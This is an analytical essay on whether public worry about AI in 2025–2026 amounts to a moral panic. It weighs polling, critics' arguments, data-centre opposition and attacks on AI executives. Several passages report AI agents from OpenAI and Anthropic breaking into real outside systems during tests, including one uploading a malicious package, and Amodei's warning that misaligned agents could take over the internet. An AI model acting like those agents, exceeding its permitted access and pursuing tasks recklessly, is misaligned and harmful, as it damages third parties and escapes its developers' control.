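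In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change of position. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable group could take over the entire internet. According to the essay, Amodei did not support a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer.

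Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and had also put the chance of a disaster "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The fear was therefore less new in 2026 than the conclusion that companies had to slow down. Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat" as early as 2014, and Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Both went on to build AI companies, which makes it hard to tell how much weight to give their warnings, but they made them years before the excitement of 2023.

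On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, Al Jazeera reported. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, he promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue such an agreement.

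Official attention therefore looks more like two waves than one spike. It did fall between them, at least in Washington and London, but no one keeps a regular count of leaders' warnings that would show how far. The second wave followed specific events, above all the break-ins of July. The three months of warnings after September are too short a period to rule out another dip, although Burnham and Guterres both set goals for 2027, which gives their governments and staff a reason to keep returning to the subject.

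### Disagreement among the authorities

The most powerful opponents of slowing down were in the American government. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a Treasury official repeated President Trump's argument about competition with China: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Someone who accepted every warning about AI could still make this strategic argument. In China, critics dismissed the American companies' proposal as a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

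In November Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes companies bending regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The charge deserves attention because Amodei's company, Anthropic, would help to shape rules that also bind its competitors. But a company can profit from a warning that is true, so the charge does not settle whether the danger is real.

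James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, writes of the people who issue warnings about AI, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not". Lewis's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by CSIS, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of false panics, after predictions of famine, overpopulation and the exhaustion of oil. Lewis suggests that nuclear weapons taught people to expect catastrophe from technology, that government failures have weakened their faith in managing change, and that companies and commentators have learned that frightening stories attract attention.

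That sentence is the weak point of the essay. Lewis explains why people might believe in a false threat but offers little evidence that this one is false, beyond the failure of earlier predictions. Lewis also leaves out warnings that proved correct. One of the listed failures is a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. Lewis counters that Covid-19 killed 7 million, but that counts only officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was too high but not far-fetched. Lewis's argument is stronger on jobs, since people have feared mass unemployment from machines for two centuries and new work has so far replaced the old.

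Other critics think that AI is dangerous but that extinction is the wrong danger to warn about. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculation that machines would become conscious. They want regulators to examine the power of large technology companies, society's dependence on privately owned infrastructure, and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups instead. Their review shows that much of the academic writing was weak, but they ended their search in September 2024 and excluded work without peer review, which includes much of the technical research on AI safety. They also argue that links between technology investors and the Trump administration moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to believe given the administration's opposition to slowing AI in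 2026.

Ordinary researchers may be closer to these critics than to the people who wrote open letters. In a 2025 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found a wide range of opinion among AI researchers and complained that it was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint. Only 4% of the researchers they invited took part, according to AI Impacts, which runs a competing survey, so the range they found may not reflect opinion in the field. But the complaint about loud voices is consistent with Grace and colleagues' results, in which no speed of AI progress had majority support.

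The authorities agree more about the need to regulate AI than about how dangerous it is. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 93% of the national security professionals favoured some regulatory standard for AI. They disagreed about whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyberattacks. About half thought it would depend entirely on how people had set up the system, while the rest were almost evenly split between those who were somewhat confident that operators could do it and those who were not.

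American politicians were far more united in the drug scare than they have been over AI. Goode and Ben-Yehuda allow for organised opponents, so disagreement alone does not rule out a moral panic. But those who resisted the call to slow AI in 2026 included the president of the United States, whose support any American slowdown would need.

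## Hostility toward AI companies, their leaders and AI itself

Distrust of AI and of the companies that build it grew in the United States between 2025 and 2026, and opposition to data centres grew faster. But only small groups, not leading politicians or much of the public, have treated anyone in the industry as an enemy, so the hostility criterion is only partly met.

Drug dealers and users were obvious folk devils in the 1980s. In the worry about AI, the folk devil could be the systems, the companies and their leaders, the people who use AI, or the people who warn about it.

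### Who the folk devil might be

AI itself is unpopular. Fortune (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, taken between 27 February and 3 March 2026, in which 26% had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had worse net ratings. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), published by the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. But people cannot shame or imprison software, so fear of software as such is closer to Goode's example of salmonella than to a drug scare.

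AI companies and their leaders are targets the public can blame, but they are not marginal, and they have more power than their accusers. The folk devils of the best-known panics had less power than their accusers. They were teenagers on beaches, crack users and, in Boise, homosexual men. According to Laughlin, Americans earning under $50,000 who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 22 points, while among those earning $100,000 or more, trust exceeded distrust by 11 points. The power of the accused makes AI an unusual case but does not rule out a moral panic, because Goode and Ben-Yehuda do not require a weak target and the panic over horror comics was partly directed at an industry.

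People who use AI fit the classic pattern of a moral panic's targets best, though mainly in the arts. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026), a paper on moral panic and AI, describes "armchair detectives" who hunt for writers using AI. Writers have lost book deals, places on prize lists and even jobs because of such suspicions. Black and other non-white writers have suffered disproportionately, and new writers are also vulnerable because they have no established style. Detection software is unreliable, so some of the accused are probably innocent. Much as in Cohen's account, the targets are weak and the accusation is moral. But AI users as a whole are too numerous to become outcasts easily, since 49% of Americans told Morning Consult in April 2026 that they used AI chatbots.

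People who warn about AI also face some hostility. Lewis and Sacks, for example, accused them of false panic and regulatory capture. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company was preparing to monitor its opponents. Activists have much less power than Anthropic, so they resemble traditional folk devils more than its executives do. However, people had threatened Anthropic's staff that spring, so the company also had an ordinary security reason to watch for trouble. Most Americans want more regulation of AI, so they are unlikely to see the people calling for it as enemies.

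### Ratings of AI companies and their leaders

Several pollsters have asked the same question more than once, so their results show whether distrust has grown. In the table, "net trust" is the share of respondents who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it.

| Measure | Earlier readings | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult: do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (May 2026) |
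| Morning Consult: feel very negative about AI | 12% (August 2025) | 18% (May 2026) |
| Morning Consult: average net trust in ten AI brands | 6.2 (early 2025), 12.1 (October 2025) | 8.5 (April 2026) |
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% (2023), 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Navigator: unfavourable view of AI | 51% (September 2026) | 45% (October 2026) |

Distrust of AI itself clearly grew between 2025 and 2026. Trust in AI companies also fell, but from a recent peak, and it remained slightly above its level at the start of each survey series. The decline was steepest among young adults. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

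The last row suggests that some of the anger may already be passing. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found opinion almost evenly split at the start of October. A month earlier, when warnings of catastrophe filled the news, opinion had been clearly negative. Two readings a month apart are weak evidence, and part of the change could be sampling error.

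Laughlin calls AI one of the most distrusted industries that Morning Consult tracks, since it ranked tenth for distrust out of 198 categories. Among people who knew the brands, average distrust was 25.5% for AI, compared with 32.2% for tobacco, 26.9% for waxing and 25.9% for prescription medicines. This level of distrust is weak evidence that people see AI companies as enemies of respectable society, because waxing brands are distrusted slightly more and few people would describe the makers of waxing products that way.

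People are also harsher about AI companies as a group than about the ones they know. When asked whether AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the share who said no was 14 points higher than the share who said yes. But 32% trusted OpenAI to do the right thing, 23% distrusted it and 44% had no opinion. ChatGPT had a net rating of 18, about twice that of its maker, OpenAI. The questions differ, but the pattern suggests that a familiar and useful product makes people less critical.

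Opinion of the companies' leaders is worse. In Morning Consult's May survey, only 12% agreed that the leaders of American AI companies were generally credible and trustworthy. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports a Pew survey from November 2026 in which 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about. A single survey cannot show whether confidence had fallen, and the question covered the whole technology industry.

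Many Americans do not know who runs the AI companies. *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026), a Verasight survey of 2,000 adults in April, found that 28% had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI's chief executive and 18% a favourable one, but 31% were not familiar with him. A Morning Consult survey published in January by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group, found that 30% viewed Altman unfavourably and 44% had no opinion. In the same survey, 49% viewed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, unfavourably, and only 18% had no opinion. Zuckerberg is therefore more likely than Altman to be seen as a national villain, but his reputation was formed largely by social media.

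The most hostile responses come from a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI, 70% did not trust Elon Musk and 71% did not trust Zuckerberg. Euronews (2026) adds that around 75% did not trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 81% did not trust Alex Karp of Palantir, a data analysis company.

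These figures probably measure unfamiliarity as well as hostility. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, the best-rated executive, had 35% trust and 65% distrust, which leaves no room for "don't know". Someone who has never heard of Amodei would have little reason to choose "trust", which may be why he did worse than the far more famous and controversial Musk. In a Caltech survey, only 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, compared with at least 92% for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Wilkins's headline about young people's passionate hatred therefore goes beyond what the trust figures can support.

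Republicans and Democrats also increasingly disagree about whether to blame the companies. Axios (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the change partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and partly to the Trump administration's support for AI. But Morning Consult found that Democrats' average net trust in AI brands was still positive in April, at 7.4. Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies in the same Harris poll.

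### Opposition to data centres

Anger about data centres is more widespread than anger at any executive. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. When the same survey asked about nuclear power plants, 53% opposed a local one, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking the question in 2001, so the data centre result reflects more than a general dislike of large projects nearby.

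The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Annenberg's spring figure is lower than Gallup's from the same period, probably because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed the data centres, while Gallup lists only degrees of support and opposition.

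Pew found a similar change in opinions about the effects of data centres. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) compares a January survey with one of 10,548 adults that ended in August.

| Data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 15 |
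| Household energy bills | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Jobs in the area | 15% | 24% | 9 |
| Local tax income | 12% | 21% | 9 |

Opinion worsened on every item, including taxes and jobs, where developers usually promise benefits. People may have turned against data centres in general and so rated them worse on everything. Or they may have learned about several problems at once, when disputes over particular projects reached the news.

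Fear of AI does not seem to be driving the rise in opposition to data centres. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, that opposition rose by 12 points, while the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within sampling error. People who used AI many times a month or almost every day were much less negative about its effect on the country than people who never used it, but they were nearly as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% compared with 64%).

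Many opponents of data centres know little about them. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* reports that most Americans felt in June 2026 that they did not know a lot about data centres. Unfamiliarity added to their unease, but people tended not to favour a local data centre however much they felt they knew. If the opposition came only from misunderstanding, it should have been much weaker among people who felt informed.

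Most of this opposition has gone through ordinary political channels. *Data center developers face mounting resistance in the U.S* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an analysis of hundreds of local government meetings, in which 90% of public comments about data centres were negative. Gallup's 71% is a better estimate of public opinion, because people who don't mind a project usually stay away from such meetings. San Francisco, New York State, Thailand and the Canadian city of Hamilton have all temporarily halted data-centre construction, according to Luccioni and LaCroix. *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) takes its title from a concession Altman made in August.

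The developers these campaigns oppose are not necessarily folk devils, because a resident worried about water or electricity bills can want a project moved or cancelled without thinking the developer wicked. President Trump is also a vocal supporter of data centres, according to Kennedy, whereas no leading politician supported the dealers in the drug scare.

### Protests, vandalism and attacks

Lawful protest against AI had spread to several countries by 2026. Protesters rallied against data centres in dozens of American states, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, and Luccioni and LaCroix list demonstrations against AI in India, Britain and France. American students booed mentions of AI in graduation speeches, which is better evidence of the mood of graduates looking for work than of any willingness to harm people.

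Violence and threats are much rarer. The table separates them from lawful protest and lists the main incidents. The accounts of the April incidents come from *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation based partly on police records. Luccioni and LaCroix report the Amsterdam incident but do not date it.

| Date | What happened | Outcome |
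|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2026 | Attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's house | Texas man charged with attempted murder and attempted arson; he pleaded not guilty |
| 15 April 2026 | A man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" | No violence and no arrest |
| Undated | Activists threw acid-filled balloons at an unfinished data centre in Amsterdam | Property damage |
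| September 2026 | Protesters ransacked an AI laboratory | Property damage and graffiti |
| November 2026 | A South Korean man threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters while talking to its chatbot, Claude | Police raided his home |

The attempted firebombing is the most serious incident. Officers found a manifesto that called for killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, so the writer saw them as enemies. In the same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin its employees' children. San Francisco police also responded to several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

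Other incidents are less clearly hostile. The man in Anthropic's lobby said he had come to warn someone, which may have been a threat, a delusion or a sincere attempt to help. The threat in South Korea was apparently a joke by a user frustrated with Claude's answers, according to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). That incident is better evidence of how seriously companies and police had come to treat such remarks than of anger at AI.

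Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reported that graffiti from the attack on the laboratory called on people to "burn the data centers". Luccioni and LaCroix record the same words on the walls of Mila, a Montréal institute. Mila is best known for academic research, so the vandals either did not distinguish it from the companies building data centres or did not think the distinction mattered.

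Ellis and colleagues describe a surge in threats and violent language in the months before July 2026, but no one publishes a regular count of attacks on the AI industry that would show how large it was. The surge they describe came about three years after public worry jumped in 2023. If general worry directly caused violence, the violence should have appeared sooner. Some specialists instead blame the industry's own language. According to Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can leave people feeling desperate. That is plausible, but most people who have heard such talk have done nothing violent, so it cannot explain much on its own.

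These attacks differ sharply from the hostility of the drug scare. In 1986 a mayor and a governor called for executing drug dealers or jailing them for life. In 2026 the calls to kill AI executives came from anonymous or marginal people, and the authorities arrested a suspect. Executives have reconsidered their security in response, but violence by a few people does not show that society regards the industry as an enemy.

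### Is AI worry an inverted moral panic?

Luccioni and LaCroix argue that worry about AI resembles an upside-down moral panic. In Cohen's account, authorities raise the alarm about a group of outsiders. With AI, they argue, the heads and investors of the leading companies raise the alarm about their own product, and the folk devil is an imaginary machine with a will of its own. In their view, fear of this machine makes the companies look powerful, attracts money and distracts the public from harms that AI already causes, such as pollution, exploited workers and copied artwork. Protesters who attack "AI" unintentionally reinforce the idea that it is a single, powerful thing. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, so each step of the argument depends on its examples and on evidence from elsewhere.

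The argument starts from the vagueness of the word "AI", which can mean a chatbot, a small program that reads medical scans or a superintelligence that does not exist. This is convincing, and it affects the polls too, since two people who say they distrust AI may have different things in mind, and a person can hate data centres while using ChatGPT every day. But protests can still have a specific target, as when residents oppose a gas-powered data centre because of its fumes.

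Luccioni and LaCroix's argument is weakest on whether the reaction counts as a panic. They define a moral panic as outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, but they do not estimate the harm from AI or compare it with the outrage. Their main example of exaggeration is the fear that AI companions will isolate people, which is only one worry among many. They also call the anxieties behind the panic "genuine and justified". Anxieties that are justified in general can still be directed at the wrong target, but they would need to show that this has happened.

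Most of the paper's examples look like ordinary political conflict. It opens by citing building bans, street protests and booing students as evidence of a resistance that it links to moral panic, but later describes bans on data centres, strikes and copyright lawsuits as "a direct political reaction" to material problems. The later description fits better, because people in these disputes want something specific from an opponent who can provide it, such as a cancelled project, a protected job or payment for their work. Only the vandalism in Amsterdam and Montréal goes beyond normal politics, and even vandalism can be a political tactic rather than a symptom of panic.

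Company leaders have voiced alarm, especially since July 2026, but so have academic scientists and non-profit groups. Weiss-Blatt, who also sees a panic, blames well-funded non-profits rather than the companies. The idea that powerful people can promote a panic is less of an inversion than it sounds, since Luccioni and LaCroix themselves cite work by Stuart Hall and colleagues on how state and media elites draw attention to a visible threat to deflect anger from deeper failures. Company leaders are unusual among such elites because they are warning about something they sell.

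Luccioni and LaCroix call AI leaders' warnings "sophisticated marketing hype", reasoning that a product that could destroy civilisation must be impressive. Investors may well react that way, but the public has not become more trusting, and the same leaders have asked for laws that would restrict their own work. Even if the warnings benefit the companies commercially, that would not show that the warnings are insincere. The same reply applies to Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

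In polls, the public seems to blame people and companies more than AI itself, contrary to the claim that the target is an imaginary machine. In Laughlin's survey, 39% agreed that AI companies' products had been used to spread misinformation, 38% that the products threatened jobs and 33% that the companies dismissed legitimate concerns. Only 20% saw a real risk that the products would end human civilisation. In a Quinnipiac poll, more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about autonomous agents.

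*The Digital Construction of Artificial Intelligence as a Crime Threat* (2026), a small study, found the same tendency. It sorted 173 comments on one YouTube video, "Can Artificial Intelligence Commit Crimes?", into stages of a moral panic. It placed 45 comments in the "folk devil" category, and in 33 comments people blamed programmers, users or technology companies for crimes by AI. It placed another 50 under "subsidence" because they played down the threat, 28 of them with jokes.

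The study is weak evidence of a panic. Its comments come from people who chose to respond to one video whose title already raised the idea of criminal AI. The categories also assume what the study would need to prove. A viewer who thought the idea silly would count as evidence of the last stage of a panic, but the simpler explanation is that this viewer never panicked. The abstract also appears to get a figure wrong. It states that 30 comments, or 29%, treated AI as a threat, but 30 out of 173 is 17%. The 50 comments that played down the threat make up 29%.

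The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that the autonomous machine is not entirely imaginary either. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a corporate security failure as an unpredictable quirk of the technology. They are right that OpenAI remains responsible, but a company can be responsible for a system that acted in ways nobody intended.

Luccioni and LaCroix's final claim, that talk of catastrophe diverts attention from present harms, has the most direct evidence against it. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this in their experiments. San Francisco's moratorium on data centres also suggests that the public was still paying attention to present harms in 2026, since it passed in October, a month after the most widely reported warnings of extinction. Governments could still be distracted even if the public is not, for example by using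 their limited expertise on rogue AI instead of pollution or copyright. Testing that would require a record of how legislators and regulators divided their time before and after the warnings, which Luccioni and LaCroix do not provide.

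## Whether the worry is out of proportion, and whether the criteria suit AI

Some prominent claims about AI go well beyond the evidence, but it is not clear that public worry does. Whether the worry is disproportionate matters more than the other four criteria, because a reaction to a real danger can meet all four. Suppose a factory poisons a town's water. Worry rises suddenly, the residents agree that the threat is serious, they turn on the factory's owners, and they calm down once engineers have cleaned the supply. The town's reaction shows concern, consensus, hostility and volatility, but nobody would call it a moral panic.

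Goode and Ben-Yehuda accepted this, and Critcher quotes their statement that the concept "rests on disproportionality". Points' *Meth and Moral Panics, Part Two*, an essay on a drug-history blog, argues that sociologists find rising concern, agreement and hostility in many kinds of collective behaviour, and that a reaction becomes a moral panic only if people are demonstrably wrong about the threat. Worry can also be excessive even if it fails other criteria, for example because it lasts for years and has no villain.

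### Signs of exaggeration

Goode and Ben-Yehuda look for exaggerated figures, invented threats, neglect of equal or greater harms, and worry that changes when the danger does not.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda's recent example of an exaggerated figure comes from an American law of 2000, which stated that traffickers brought 50,000 women and children into the country each year. The government later paid 22 groups to look for victims. They report that one group in Dallas spent a year alerting hospitals, police stations and shelters, and found three victims.

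The most alarming figures about AI are probabilities, which nobody can check by searching for victims but which can be compared with other estimates. The Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10% was above the median AI researcher but not far from the average. The title of Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes much further and presents extinction as inevitable. Goode and Ben-Yehuda count it as inflation when campaigners present a severe harm as the inevitable result of a lesser one. Even the Harvard audience that had just heard Soares speak gave an average estimate of only 57%.

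Invented threats are harder to find in the worry about AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, people in several countries accused day-care workers of satanic abuse, and investigators found no evidence of it. Deepfakes and AI-assisted fraud, by contrast, do exist. Extinction from AI is a forecast, which may be wrong without having been made up.

The Y2K scare shows how hard it can be to judge a forecast even afterwards. Many experts expected computers to fail at the start of 2000 because their software could not handle the date. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention it among exaggerated fears, since the problems were minor and scattered. But programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the quiet New Year does not prove that the alarm was excessive. If safety research or regulation prevents an AI disaster, the worry that prompted the research or regulation may look like a false alarm too.

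Goode and Ben-Yehuda illustrate the neglect of greater harms with the sociologist Barry Glassner's comparison of "road rage" and drunk driving in America. Road rage killed a couple of dozen motorists a year and drunk driving about 16,000, yet road rage attracted more concern. Americans have mostly avoided this mistake with AI. They named nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as more likely causes of extinction, and few put AI among the country's main problems. In the Chapman University survey of October 2026, however, people feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change. That ranking is hard to defend on the damage done so far, and whether it is right about future damage depends on forecasts that experts dispute.

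Goode uses the LSD scare of the 1960s to show that researchers can recognise disproportion without measuring it exactly. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and more dangerous than the Vietnam War. The next year the journal Science published a weak study that appeared to show LSD damaged chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 got far less attention. Journalists also repeated a false story about six young men who took LSD and went blind from staring at the sun. Goode argues that reporters could have exposed such claims by calling an expert, but believed them because they matched what people already thought about drug users.

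Some coverage of AI has a similar tone. The Daily Mail, for example, asked whether people were creating a monster. But the strongest alarm came in the autumn of 2026, after break-ins that the companies responsible had confirmed. Goode also counts politicians' proposals to suspend ordinary constitutional protections as a warning sign. The main American proposals on AI, such as outside testing and a power to block risky training, are much milder.

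### Worry and danger over time

In the drug scare, concern was low when drug use peaked, but then soared as casual use fell. This is the clearest sign that concern was out of proportion, but that judgment depends on which danger one counts. Goode (1989), in *American Drug Panic of the 1980s*, compared two ways of defining a social problem. Objectivists define it by the measurable damage it does, and constructionists by the concern people express. Some constructionists had argued that the harm from drugs was shrinking while concern grew. Goode answered that key indicators of misuse had risen along with concern, and suggested that researchers might need to combine the two approaches.

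The apparent danger from AI also depends on whether one measures it by users, capabilities or recorded harm. The table compares changes in Americans' worry with changes in the technology.

| Period | Change in AI | Change in worry |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022–August 2023 | ChatGPT spread to the public | Pew: up from 38% to 52% |
| 2023–2025 | Companies released more capable models | Pew: down from 52% to 50%; Gallup: down from 40% to 31% |
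| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Models improved very quickly | Pew: up from 50% to 52%; Gallup: up from 31% to 39% |
| March–September 2026 | Companies disclosed that models had broken into outside systems | Quinnipiac: down from 55% to 53%; YouGov: rising concern about serious risks |

Worry jumped in 2023, although researchers' estimates of extinction risk hardly changed over roughly the same period. Such a jump could be a sign of panic, or of people noticing an old danger late. Points uses the term "novelty error" for cases where people discover a problem that has been there all along. Such an error explains why worry starts when it does, but leaves open whether the worry is too great.

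After 2023, AI capabilities grew much faster than public worry. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the reasoning test of that name. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. More capable systems can generally do more damage if they go wrong or if criminals control them, although a high score on puzzles is not a danger in itself. The mismatch between worry and capability differs from the one between worry about drugs and drug use, because for two years Americans' worry about AI fell or stayed level as AI became more powerful.

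The break-ins of 2026 are more direct evidence of a change in the danger. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

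These incidents make the fear that AI systems will break into outside computers against their developers' wishes much less speculative. Until 2026 a sceptic could reasonably dismiss it as science fiction. The incidents are weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because the models did not set out on their own to escape. People had asked them to attack computers and had also made the configuration mistake. Companies may also have searched their records more carefully after OpenAI's announcement, in which case the run of disclosures makes the danger seem to have grown more suddenly than it did.

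Most of the worry came before the break-ins became public. Concern had jumped three years earlier, and the increases that Gallup and Quinnipiac found between 2025 and 2026 had already happened by May. The break-ins cannot have caused that worry, but they give some support to people who already feared a loss of control.

### Measuring a harm that has not happened

The most serious objection to calling worry about AI either proportionate or disproportionate is that nobody can measure a catastrophe that has not happened. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar made a general version of this argument in 2001. According to Cavanagh's *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), Ungar held that risks always lie in the future, so nobody can verify them and it makes no sense to call them exaggerated.

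Goode's defence of the concept contains a partial reply. Goode points out that two critics, Cornwell and Linders, contradict themselves by arguing both that nobody can compare the size of a threat with the size of a reaction and that the reaction to LSD was proportionate. Similarly, someone who believes that the danger from AI cannot be estimated has no grounds for calling the worry either a panic or justified. But the reply works only against people who make both claims, since a critic who simply refuses to judge is consistent.

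A better reply is that forecasts can be more or less reasonable before anyone knows the outcome. A family can pay too much for fire insurance even if its house has never burned down. Insurers know this because they have records of many houses, but no one has similar records of civilisations that built advanced AI. Forecasters can still make predictions about smaller events that would probably come first. In September 2026, Amodei warned that misaligned agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, which is specific enough to check in September 2027. Because Amodei said "could", a year without a takeover would not refute the warning, but a series of such warnings that did not come true would count against the people who made them.

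By this standard the public does not look especially alarmist. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median probability of a major AI disaster by 2050 was well below the experts'. The public looks more alarmist about extinction. In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought it likely, whereas the median AI researcher gave it about a 5% chance. A substantial minority of voters therefore seems much more pessimistic than a typical researcher, though most voters are not.

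Even a small chance of a very large harm can justify concern. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million deaths on average, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million. Anyone who accepts either figure has good reason to be "somewhat concerned". But the same arithmetic can justify almost any fear if the possible disaster is big enough, so the strength of the argument depends on the evidence for the probability.

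Another test, from Goode and Ben-Yehuda, is what frightened people do during a panic. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI and wanted more regulation, but only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. That response would be excessive only if the danger were close to zero, and few experts believe it is.

### Whose standard of proportion?

Calling a reaction disproportionate implies that some other reaction would have been right. The criminologist P. J. Waddington made this point in 1986 against Stuart Hall and colleagues, who had described British alarm over mugging as a moral panic. They had argued that street robbery was not getting dramatically worse, and Waddington replied that they had confused the growth in the number of crimes with the rate of growth. If robberies go from 100 to 200 and then to 300, the growth rate falls from 100% to 50%,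 but there are still 100 more victims each year. According to Garland, Waddington also disputed their view of how people should respond to violent crime and the suffering of its victims.

Garland suspects that researchers rarely find a moral panic when they share the moral concern behind it. Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about exaggerated threats, set out to debunk alarm over child pornography on the internet but became convinced that the problem was real and neglected. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several specialists in moral panic, including Jenkins and Goode, declined to apply the term to the American reaction, although they noted that the reaction fitted the model in most respects. One reason was uncertainty about further attacks. Garland thinks the main reason was ethical, since few people want to voice scepticism in front of grieving families.

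People who describe worry about AI as a panic have commitments too, and these can be nearly opposite. Grady and Castro wanted legislators to hold off on new rules for generative AI, whereas Luccioni and LaCroix, who call the episode an inverted panic, want more attention to pollution and exploited workers. Waddington's criticism affects how to interpret the 55% of AI researchers who blamed public concern largely on misunderstanding, though it does not change the poll results. Some may have been correcting factual errors, and others may have thought that the benefits of AI justified more risk than the public would accept. Whether the data-centre protests count as ordinary politics also depends partly on whether one finds the protesters' complaints reasonable.

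Waddington's arithmetic is also a reason to be cautious about the break-ins, because an increase from no known incidents to several is an infinite rate of growth but still only several incidents.

### Dangers without a villain or an ending

Ungar doubted that moral panic was the right model for modern technological dangers. Moral panics have a folk devil, but blame for a nuclear accident or a polluted river passes from one institution to another and often settles on the routine practices of a large organisation. In Ungar's account, powerful groups usually start moral panics, while alarm about technology more often comes from below and is directed at the powerful. As Critcher summarises the argument, Ungar also saw the older panics as local, with apparent remedies, and the newer anxieties as global, with no definitive solution. The newer anxieties therefore have no obvious end point.

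Much of this fits AI. People blame the AI companies, the users who misuse their products, and governments that fail to regulate them. The companies point to their competitors, and American officials point to China. Residents rather than officials lead the opposition to data centres. Warnings of extinction fit less well, because many of them come from prominent scientists and the heads of the companies.

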